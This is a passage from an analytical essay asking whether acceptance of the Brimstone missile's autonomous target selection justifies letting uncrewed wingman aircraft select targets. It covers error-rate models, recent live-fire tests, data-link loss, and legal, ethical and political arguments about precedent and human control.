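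Independence is the weakest assumption. All the judgements rely on the same target library, so errors will tend to cluster. Suppose, as an extreme case, that farmers in one district out of fifty use a tractor that the software always mistakes for a personnel carrier, and that the software makes no mistakes anywhere else. The chance of any error in a randomly chosen district would then be 2 per cent, but in that one district the wingman would accept every tractor it saw. The average over all districts would still be 5.6, because an average does not depend on whether the errors are independent, so the last column is more trustworthy than the one before it.

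The missile's figure in the table is low partly because it covers a single launch, while the wingman's covers a whole sortie. If an air force fired 280 missiles and each examined one tractor, the chance of at least one error would also be 99.7 per cent.

Counting errors for each tank the weapon finds is fairer. Suppose there are four tanks in the district and the wingman recognises all of them. It also accepts 5.6 civilian vehicles on average, so more than half of what it accepts is civilian. Now suppose a pilot sends each of the 280 missiles to a valley where somebody has reported a tank, and each valley also contains one tractor. On average, at most 5.6 missiles would go for the tractor, and the rest would have a tank to hit. The software is equally accurate in both cases. The missiles do better because a person with a recent report has sent them to places with about as many tanks as tractors,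 while the wingman searches among seventy times as many civilian vehicles as tanks.

This is a serious problem for the claim that a wingman would merely do what the missile does. Recognition software that is acceptable for a four-second search of a valley can be unacceptable for a two-hour search of a district, so approval of the missile does not automatically extend to the aircraft.

Engineers and commanders can reduce this risk. A smaller search area, better sensors or a person's confirmation would each lower it substantially, and the table's last row shows a lower risk than the missile's. The Red Cross's proposed limits on duration and area would reduce the number of objects examined, and its proposed limit on strikes would cap the number of mistaken attacks. The model is a reason to ask how many protected objects a wingman will meet and who checks its choices, not a reason to reject every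 wingman that selects targets.

### What a wingman could do better

A wingman has some advantages as a searcher. Brimstone in radar-only mode has one sensor and a few seconds, whereas a wingman can carry a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar, and can return for another look. If the wingman had to accept a vehicle on two looks before treating it as a target, and the errors were independent, the chance of error on each vehicle would fall from 0.02 to 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02). Over 280 vehicles, the chance of at least one error would be about 11 per cent.

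A second look with the same radar from the same direction would achieve much less, since the tractor has not changed shape. A look from another angle or with a different sensor is more likely to correct the mistake. Watching the vehicle is also more likely to correct it, since one that tows a plough across a field for five minutes is probably not a personnel carrier. A missile does not have time to watch for that long.

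The wingman also does not need to attack before its fuel runs out, because it can land with its missiles unused. Its pilot can recall it while the link works.

A long search therefore exposes more civilians to the wingman's errors, but it also gives the aircraft longer to examine each vehicle and collect new pictures. If the pilot looks at those pictures and approves the particular vehicle on the screen, the two-hour-old order hardly matters, because the pilot has just judged the attack on fresh information. A wingman used this way could be under closer human control than the missile fired over the ridge. It would also no longer be selecting its target in the sense that the argument from precedent requires.

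Checking adds to the pilot's workload. In the example, the wingman would show its pilot about ten vehicles in two hours, or one every 12 minutes, and four of the ten would be tanks. With four wingmen searching similar districts, the pilot would have to judge a vehicle every three minutes while flying a fighter, and might well catch fewer than 95 per cent of the errors.

### Who authorises a wingman's weapons

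The US Air Force's general rule is that humans keep the authority to release weapons from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Officials emphasised this early in 2026, when prototypes began flying with inert missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. After a prototype fired a live missile in July, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* put the rule more strongly, stating that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

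In the same press release, General Dale White, who manages the programme, said the tests showed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot names a target and the aircraft then handles the manoeuvring, the launch conditions and the missile. They are hard to reconcile if the parameters can be an area and a type of target, because the pilot would then be approving a search, much as the pilot at the ridge does with Brimstone. The press release does not define the parameters, but its emphasis on the release decision suggests that the Air Force intends the pilot to name the target.

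The rule is also a policy that a later chief of staff could change, since Directive 3000.09 does not forbid weapons that select their own targets.

Live firings give some evidence of what people do in practice. Descriptions of the four firings in the table come from Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025), Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025), Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026) and D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026).

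| Aircraft and date | Target | What the aircraft did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey), 29 November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Detected and tracked the target with its own radar and fired, according to its maker, Baykar | Not public |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia), 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Adjusted its position and fired | An operator on an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot; a crewed Super Hornet helped to track the target |
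| YFQ-44A (United States), July 2026 | Simulated aircraft | Took in data on the target's position and fired | An operator ordered it to engage that target |
| YFQ-42A (United States), November 2026 | Simulated aircraft | Fired from an internal weapons bay | Not described in detail |

The Australian test is the best documented. Once the Ghost Bat was airborne, the operator on the E-7A took what Boeing calls "custodianship" of it, which included responsibility for safety and for overseeing the engagement. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Australian air force, gave a similar account, according to Defense-Aerospace. A crewed fighter had helped to find the target, and a person had approved the attack. Boeing nevertheless called the event an "autonomous weapon engagement" in a press release carried by Joint Forces News' *CCA Missile Engagement from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025), and a reader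 who saw only that phrase could easily conclude that the aircraft had chosen the target.

The American shot in July followed a similar order. A vice-president at Anduril, which makes the aircraft, told Trevithick that the software "ingested a target track", an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed". The Air Force chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, said the missile had been "tracking the target", according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The target existed only in software, so the shot cannot have tested whether anyone had identified a real aircraft correctly.

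Turkey's test may have left more to the machine. Baykar said its uncrewed aircraft independently used a radar-guided missile against a target outside its operator's line of sight. But an aircraft can find a target with its own radar and still wait for permission to fire. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* noted that it was unclear how far crewed fighters had controlled the drone. The public accounts give too little detail to count the test as machine target selection.

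None of the four descriptions mentions an airliner or any other protected object that the aircraft had to avoid attacking, so the model's *n* was zero as far as anyone outside the programmes knows. The firings show that uncrewed aircraft can launch missiles on command, but provide no evidence about the error rate of an aircraft that searches for targets itself. They were also all air-to-air. Air combat is to be the main job of the first American wingmen, and there is usually much less civilian traffic in the sky over a war than on the roads below.

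Operators may soon have less attention to give each aircraft. In June 2025 a single operator aboard an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target (Australian Department of Defence, *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone*, 2025). In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). The US Air Force wants at least 500 first-generation wingmen by 2032 (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026). Keeping a person in charge of every weapon release will be harder with hundreds of aircraft than it was in four carefully prepared tests.

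### Losing the data link

The American rule requires a human operator who "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". An enemy with a jammer will try to break that control, and the Air Force's press release does not cover what happens if the jamming succeeds.

The cautious approach is for a wingman that loses contact to stop attacking and fly home. Devitt supports this with the example of an uncrewed aircraft that normally identifies targets using its own image recognition, a human operator and confirmation from other intelligence sources. If jamming leaves it with only its own camera and software, there may no longer be enough justification to treat an object as a target, and the aircraft may have to withdraw. This is also the most natural reading of the American rule, since an operator who can't reach the aircraft can't decide to release its weapons.

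A less cautious policy would let the wingman finish an attack that a person has already approved. If the link fails ten seconds after the pilot sees a tank on the screen and orders the attack, the wingman is in much the same position as a fire-and-forget missile launched at that tank. The pilot chose the target but can no longer stop the attack. The danger is that the wingman could lose sight of the tank, find another vehicle nearby and attack it under the old approval.

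The third possibility is that the wingman keeps searching and attacking within limits set before take-off, which removes the human check when conditions are worst. If jamming cuts the link for only 15 minutes of the two-hour search, the wingman judges 35 vehicles without a check and the other 245 with one. The chance of at least one uncorrected error then rises from 24 per cent to about 61 per cent.

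Commanders would still have a strong reason to let a wingman attack without a link. If every wingman goes home when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat the whole force with jammers, which may be cheaper than shooting the aircraft down. A rule that a person must approve each attack will be much harder to keep in a war where it means hundreds of aircraft turn back than in a test over the Mojave Desert. What a wingman does without a link is therefore better evidence of how its owner sees machine target selection than what it does with one.

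A working link can also carry false data. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who trusts a normally reliable data feed after an enemy secretly replaces it with a false one. A pilot who approves targets from a wingman's pictures could be deceived in the same way, and the assumption that a person catches 95 per cent of errors would then be wrong without anyone noticing.

As a middle course, an air force could give each approval an expiry time. In the valley that one civilian vehicle enters every half hour, the approval would have to lapse after about 90 seconds for a commander to be 95 per cent sure that nobody had driven in since the last look. In a desert where one vehicle passes in a week, it could stand for more than eight hours. No air force appears to have published such a limit for its wingmen.

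## What accepting the missile commits anyone to

Written out step by step, the argument from precedent looks like this:

1. Brimstone selects targets without a human choosing them.
2. Governments and armed forces accept this.
3. A wingman that selected targets would not differ from Brimstone in any way that matters.
4. So a wingman may select targets too.

### Testing the premises

Brimstone selects its own target only if the crew has not already picked one out. For this reason, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), counted the missile as autonomous only to the extent that crews program it to look for certain characteristics rather than one specific target. Crootof also quotes a 2007 RAF publication that called Brimstone "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". Ten years later, British doctrine stated that the country had no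 fully autonomous weapons. The RAF may have meant only that the missile needed no help after launch, but the phrase makes it harder for anyone in the ministry to deny that Brimstone selects targets.

The best evidence for the second premise, that armed forces accept this, is the salvo at Sebha. People had probably found the group of vehicles there first, so "this" covers less than it seems to. A defender of the argument could narrow the first premise to the claim that Brimstone only divides up a group that people have chosen. But the conclusion would then cover only a wingman that does the same, which far fewer people object to. Or the defender could keep the broad premise and cite Britain's purchase of a missile with an indirect mode, but buying the missile is weaker evidence of acceptance than using that mode.

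What anyone is committed to also depends on whether they accepted the missile. The Ministry of Defence bought Brimstone, so one can fairly ask why it would refuse a similar wingman. A campaigner who never approved of the missile can oppose the wingman without inconsistency.

Whether a wingman differs from the missile in any relevant way depends on the mission. If a pilot confines the wingman to one valley for a few seconds, the claim that it doesn't is fairly plausible. If the pilot sends it over a district for two hours, it may examine hundreds of civilian vehicles where the missile would have met one. It may also choose where to search, which people do for Brimstone. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, adopts Horowitz's three levels of munitions, platforms and operational systems, and notes that all three can select and engage targets but have fundamentally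 different capabilities.

Crootof's wider point is that the choice of comparison can settle the answer in advance. If a wingman is like a weapon, it is lawful as long as people can use it lawfully. If it is like a soldier, it must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants by itself, and Crootof thought no machine could do that. The argument from precedent relies on the comparison with a weapon, while the name "wingman", which normally means another pilot, suggests the comparison with a soldier. Crootof considers both misleading, because one understates how independently such a machine can act and the other overstates it. (Crootof admits to having switched between them in the earlier article.)

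Crootof thinks that animals are in many ways a better comparison. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German ones ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs went for the Soviet tanks because they recognised the smell. A wingman with a badly chosen target library could fail in much the same way. Nobody would decide whether to use the dogs by asking whether the army had already accepted guided shells. But the comparison gives lawyers little help, since hardly any law covers animals that fight.

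Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that people accept the missile and have no reason to treat the wingman differently. Whether the wingman is therefore lawful, right or likely to be accepted depends on the kind of precedent the missile has set.

### Precedent in law

In an English or American court, an earlier ruling can bind later judges. No court has ruled on Brimstone, and one government's decision to buy a missile does not bind any other. What states do can still create customary international law, but only if states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Governments often greet visiting presidents with a guard of honour, for example, but they do so out of courtesy, so omitting it breaks no law.

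Brimstone's autonomous mode is a poor basis for customary international law. Few states own the missile, only one RAF use of the mode has been publicly confirmed, and Britain has not published a legal justification for letting the missile select targets. Other governments probably know too little about the practice to have accepted it.

A supporter of wingmen may not need to rely on custom, however. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that states may do what international law does not prohibit. Crootof notes that a judge on the court's successor criticised this principle in 2010 as outdated. Under this principle, opponents have to show that a prohibition exists, and weapons already in service are evidence against one. Asaro, for instance, argued that the law of war forbids anyone to delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. Crootof replied that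 no treaty contains such a rule and that practice is evidence against it, since many automated weapons would break it and critics rarely object to them on that ground.

That is a strong reply to a claim about existing law. It was stronger in 2015, when Crootof wrote that armed forces were using autonomous weapons with little criticism. By November 2026, 98 states wanted binding rules. But a state can ask for a new rule without claiming that existing law already contains it, so Crootof's point still mostly holds.

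If Brimstone is lawful, then selecting targets does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. That still leaves open whether a particular wingman may lawfully search for and attack targets in a particular district. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use unlawfully by shooting a civilian. Crootof recounts Schmitt's example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could lawfully fire them at troops in an empty desert, although they could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

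Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons before using them. Reviewers make assumptions about how long the weapon will search, who will set the search area and what is likely to be in it. If any of these changes, the review's conclusion may no longer hold. Crootof argues that reviewers should test an autonomous weapon in many real and simulated situations and clear it only for circumstances sufficiently similar to those. Clearing Brimstone for use against tanks in a desert would not cover its use in a town, and it certainly wouldn't cover an aircraft that decides when to launch it.

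Durrant-Whyte made a similar point about testing at the same hearing. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's transcript, he said that a self-driving car can meet an infinite number of situations, so no amount of testing can guarantee that its code will work in all of them. He also warned that people can take an algorithm approved for one job and use it harmfully in another. When he told the Lords that autonomous weapons are nothing new, he was talking about the technology, and he did not say that approval for one weapon carries over to the next.

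Brimstone's target library does not change in flight, but a wingman that learns by adjusting its own software between sorties could become quite different from the aircraft that reviewers cleared. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular re-evaluation or a ban on learning in the field.

Crootof also argues that a commander can judge before launching Brimstone that any attack it might make would be proportionate, because so little time passes between launch and impact. The commander must know the missile's limitations and allow for what might change in flight. Crootof thought too much was unpredictable on extended missions or in unfamiliar surroundings for anyone to make that judgement, and concluded that armed forces could not lawfully use the autonomous weapons of 2015 in those conditions. Crootof's argument that autonomous weapons are already in lawful use therefore does not extend to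 a machine sent out alone for hours.

What a weapon can attack matters as well as how long it can search. Crootof puts the Israeli Harpy in the same category as Brimstone, although a Harpy can circle for hours. But Harpy attacks only radars, and a narrow class of target can partly make up for a long search. That would not apply to a wingman looking for anything that resembles an armoured vehicle.

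### Precedent in ethics

In ethics, people are expected to treat like cases alike, even though an earlier decision does not bind them as it might in a court. Someone who approves of one attack and condemns another has to point to a morally relevant difference between them. Whether the machine has landing gear is irrelevant, but it may well matter that someone looked at the target area a minute before one attack and two hours before the other.

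Changing either judgement would meet this demand. If a parent lets one twin stay up until ten and sends the other to bed at eight, the second twin can reasonably complain, and the parent can respond by letting both stay up or by sending both to bed at eight. Similarly, someone who sees no relevant difference between Brimstone and a wingman can accept both or reject both.

Campaigners have faced a test of this kind. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2024), Lord Hamilton, a member of the committee on AI in weapon systems, recalled asking Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, an automatic gun fitted to ships. The campaigners said their objection did not apply to it. Hamilton plainly thought this weakened their case, since Phalanx can identify targets and open fire by itself.

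The exemption is easier to defend than he suggested. Phalanx mostly shoots at missiles, which have nobody on board. It protects a ship whose crew can switch it off and may have only seconds to react to an attack. These differences matter under most of the rules that campaigners support. But Phalanx can also fire at crewed aircraft, so anyone who says that no machine may ever decide that a person dies still has to explain why they would exempt it.

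None of these reasons applies to a radar-only Brimstone fired over a ridge. A tank has a crew, the pilot probably can't stop the missile, and the missile is not being used as a last-second defence. Campaigners who exempt Phalanx for these reasons therefore need not accept Brimstone, and to be consistent they probably have to object to this use of it.

People's acceptance of a weapon can still matter ethically. If armed forces had used it for decades, published the results and defended it against critics, its continued use would be some evidence that it does less harm than people feared. Brimstone's autonomous mode has had too little such use and scrutiny for its acceptance to be strong evidence.

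### Precedent in politics

A practice can also become a precedent simply because people get used to it. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, the political scientists Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that scholars look for new norms, meaning standards of what is appropriate, mainly in open debate such as treaty talks, and overlook those that grow out of practice. Engineers, trainers and crews help to set such standards when they design, test and use weapons, mostly out of public view.

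Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well in an organisation. Procedural norms can define what fundamental norms mean in practice. For example, every government may agree that humans must control weapons, while the daily routine of a missile crew determines what counts as "control".

Brimstone fits this account quite well. Buyers had to be satisfied that it was an efficient way for a busy aircrew to destroy tanks, but they did not have to win a public argument about whether a missile may choose which tank crew to kill. Once the missile has been in service for years, people can mistake its familiarity for a sign that such an argument was won.

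Air defence provides more evidence. In *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automation in 28 air defence systems and examined several notorious failures. They cite an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Bode (2021) summarised their conclusion that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations.

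As missiles get faster, designers could automate detection and then identification. The operator would keep the authority to fire but would have only a few seconds to decide and only the computer's classification to go on. The next customer would buy this arrangement as a system "with a human in control", and it would become the standard for judging the system after that.

A practice can apparently survive a disaster once enough navies depend on it. In 1988, an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, one of the failures that Bode and Watts examined. Crootof says that the ship's Aegis combat system may have played a part. In 2015, Crootof counted six countries, including the United States, that still used Aegis, and found that not even the harshest critics of autonomous weapons called its use unlawful in itself.

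A practice can even outlast a formal agreement against it. Bode and Huelss (2017) give the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. Governments had agreed in the 1930s that submarines must normally bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but both sides largely abandoned this rule during the war.

The resulting norm is not necessarily a good one. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode points out that slavery was once a norm in this sense, because people treated it as appropriate behaviour. Durrant-Whyte and Bode agree that autonomous weapons have been around for a long time. Durrant-Whyte finds this reassuring, but Bode argued in a 2018 essay on The Next Web that existing weapons are already "setting undesirable standards".

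The claim that each weapon makes the next easier to accept is plausible but hard to prove. A catalogue of 28 systems can show that automation is widespread, but not that one system led to another, since each navy may have automated separately in response to faster missiles. Brimstone's history also partly contradicts the idea of a steady drift towards less human control, because one reason the RAF added the laser seeker was to let a person point out the target.

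Governments can therefore influence how practice develops, but only if they pay attention to it. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues expect state practice to keep shaping norms as long as there are no global rules. There will probably be none for some years after the November review conference.

### From missile to wingman in small steps

Someone could also argue for the wingman in small steps, starting from missiles that armed forces already use, which divide up their targets by a rule fixed before launch. Cooperating missiles, such as SPEAR with the planned Orchestrike software, would do so by radio in flight, which seems a modest improvement. An expendable carrier is not very different from a cooperating missile with more fuel, and a wingman is a carrier that can land. If none of these steps is big enough to matter, the wingman seems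 as acceptable as the missile.

The same trick works with search time. If a four-second search is acceptable, one more second can hardly make it wrong. Repeating that step 7,196 times would justify a two-hour search.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. The error is to assume that a difference too small to matter once will still not matter after thousands of repetitions. In the invented example of the wingman over a district, each civilian vehicle added only a small risk of a mistake, but together they made at least one mistake almost certain.

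The reasoning also works backwards. Someone who believes that a two-hour hunt by a machine is wrong can take away one second at a time and conclude that Brimstone's four seconds are wrong too. Because this form of argument can make both weapons seem acceptable or both unacceptable, depending on where someone starts, it supports neither conclusion.

Durrant-Whyte told the committee that autonomy is "a matter of degree", and that AI is largely applied statistics, with neural networks dating back to 1957. His picture of a steep but straight line suggests that engineers never made a sudden leap, and he may well be right. But accepting one degree of autonomy doesn't commit anyone to accepting a higher one, just as accepting cars at 20 miles per hour past a school doesn't make 100 acceptable. Durrant-Whyte didn't claim otherwise, and in the same evidence he said that people had to supervise such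 systems and that the real issue was how far a computer makes the decisions.

Lord Sedwill did distinguish between individual autonomous weapons and a command system that a government hands over to an algorithm. A single wingman that picks out one tank belongs in the first category. Several hundred wingmen that assign targets to one another and decide where to search next would be much closer to the second, even if each aircraft were identical to the first. Sedwill's distinction is therefore a good reason not to approve a force of wingmen after inspecting only one.

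Sedwill also said he would want "much closer human control" over offensive weapons than over defensive ones. Hunting tanks is normally offensive, so on his view the long history of automatic defences is a poor guide to how much freedom a wingman should have.

Some of the steps from missile to wingman also look small only because of how people describe them. Calling a wingman "a carrier that can land" leaves out that it may carry its own missiles and decide when to launch them. Moving launch approval from a person to the machine is a large change, even if the hardware is almost the same.

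A rule may need a fixed line even where there is no natural boundary. Driving at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, but with a speed limit drivers know how fast they may go and the police can check that they comply. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' limit of fewer than ten submunitions works in the same way. Nobody thinks the difference between nine and ten is morally important, but governments can check the number, and a fixed limit stops a manufacturer from adding one more each year.

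Fixed lines are especially useful when each new weapon is a revised version of the last. Crootof reports the complaint that states evade legal reviews by presenting a new weapon as a minor modification of one they have already approved. Changes to the American B61 nuclear bomb, for example, set off a dispute about whether it had become a new weapon. Suppose a missile may search for two minutes, and each of five upgrades adds two more. If reviewers compare each version only with the previous one, they may approve all five upgrades, and with them a twelve-minute search they would have rejected at the start. With a fixed ten-minute limit, they would reject the fifth upgrade.

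Any such line will forbid some harmless attacks and allow some bad ones. The usual legal duties must therefore still apply to the attacks it allows, just as a driver under the speed limit can be reckless in fog.

### Permit both, restrict both or limit both

Someone who sees no relevant difference between the missile and the wingman might conclude that armed forces may use the wingman. The best argument for this is that Brimstone sets a fairly low standard, which a wingman able to take a second look or check with its pilot could exceed. If governments allowed the missile but banned the wingman, commanders might use the missile and kill a farmer whom the wingman would not have attacked.

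*Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a philosophical policy paper, argues against banning autonomous weapons but supports special technical standards of reliability and legal standards that make it possible to allocate responsibility. According to The Next Web, the United States told a UN meeting in 2018 that such weapons could make it easier to follow the law of war because they are more precise.

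The weakness of this case is that it compares a good wingman, which nobody has publicly tested, with the missile at its worst. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, raises another difficulty in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to the Lords committee. He objects to judging machines by the record of human failure, because if human conduct gets worse, the standard for machines drops too. The same objection applies to judging a wingman by Brimstone, because a weapon designed around 1996 for use against Soviet tank columns is not an obvious minimum standard for one designed in 2026.

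The opposite conclusion is that armed forces should restrict the missile as well. If the objection to the wingman is that no person has judged the particular vehicle and its surroundings, the same objection applies to the missile fired over the ridge. Its short flight makes a mistake less likely, but still leaves no one able to notice one.

Enemark makes this argument about Harpy. Its designers limited how long and where it can fly, but Enemark denies that it is under meaningful human control because it apparently won't hold fire if people unexpectedly come close to the target radar, which could happen even in a short time. Brimstone has the same defect when a bus pulls up beside a tank. Enemark also thinks human control means less when someone can hand it to the machine by flicking a switch, and a dual-mode Brimstone fits that description fairly well.

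Restricting the missile might not limit the RAF much either. Only one RAF use of the self-guiding mode is publicly known, and crews can often guide the missile by laser instead. Crootof found that governments give up a weapon more readily if they have another way to do the same thing.

But the mode is most valuable in the kind of war Brimstone was designed for, where an aircraft that stays to hold a laser on a tank may not survive. Enemark's objection also applies to many weapons besides missiles, since an artillery shell can't abort its attack if a bus is in the way either. Anyone who would restrict Brimstone but not artillery therefore needs a further objection to machines selecting targets.

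A third possibility is to permit both weapons, but only within the same limits, so that the rules depend on the kind of attack rather than the kind of machine. Many people tolerated Brimstone because it briefly searched a small area that somebody knew about, and a commander can impose those conditions on an aircraft too.

A rule on target selection can allow some attacks by a machine and forbid others by the same machine. Suppose, for example, that a machine may select an armoured vehicle only within two minutes of a person last looking at the search area, only within five square kilometres, and only once for each approval (the numbers are invented). A Brimstone that a pilot fires on a one-minute-old report would comply, but the same missile fired on a ten-minute-old report would not. A wingman searching a district for two hours would break the limit, but one whose pilot has just looked at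 fresh pictures of a valley could select a tank there.

Several authors have proposed something similar. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, considers "meaningful human control" useless without further refinement and proposes judging it by time, geography and discernment. Enemark accepts that the right degree of control can vary with the situation, though Harpy's limits did not satisfy him. Crootof also proposes addressing the legal problems through regulation that specifies when armed forces may use such weapons.

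Of the three positions, this one best fits the reasons people have given for accepting Brimstone. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks a machine should never single out a person to kill, however short the time limit. It also leaves the hardest disagreements to whoever sets the limits, and the history of air defence suggests that armed forces will want to raise those limits. Brimstone can't stay in the air long enough to search for two hours, but a wingman could search that long if someone changed its two-minute limit.
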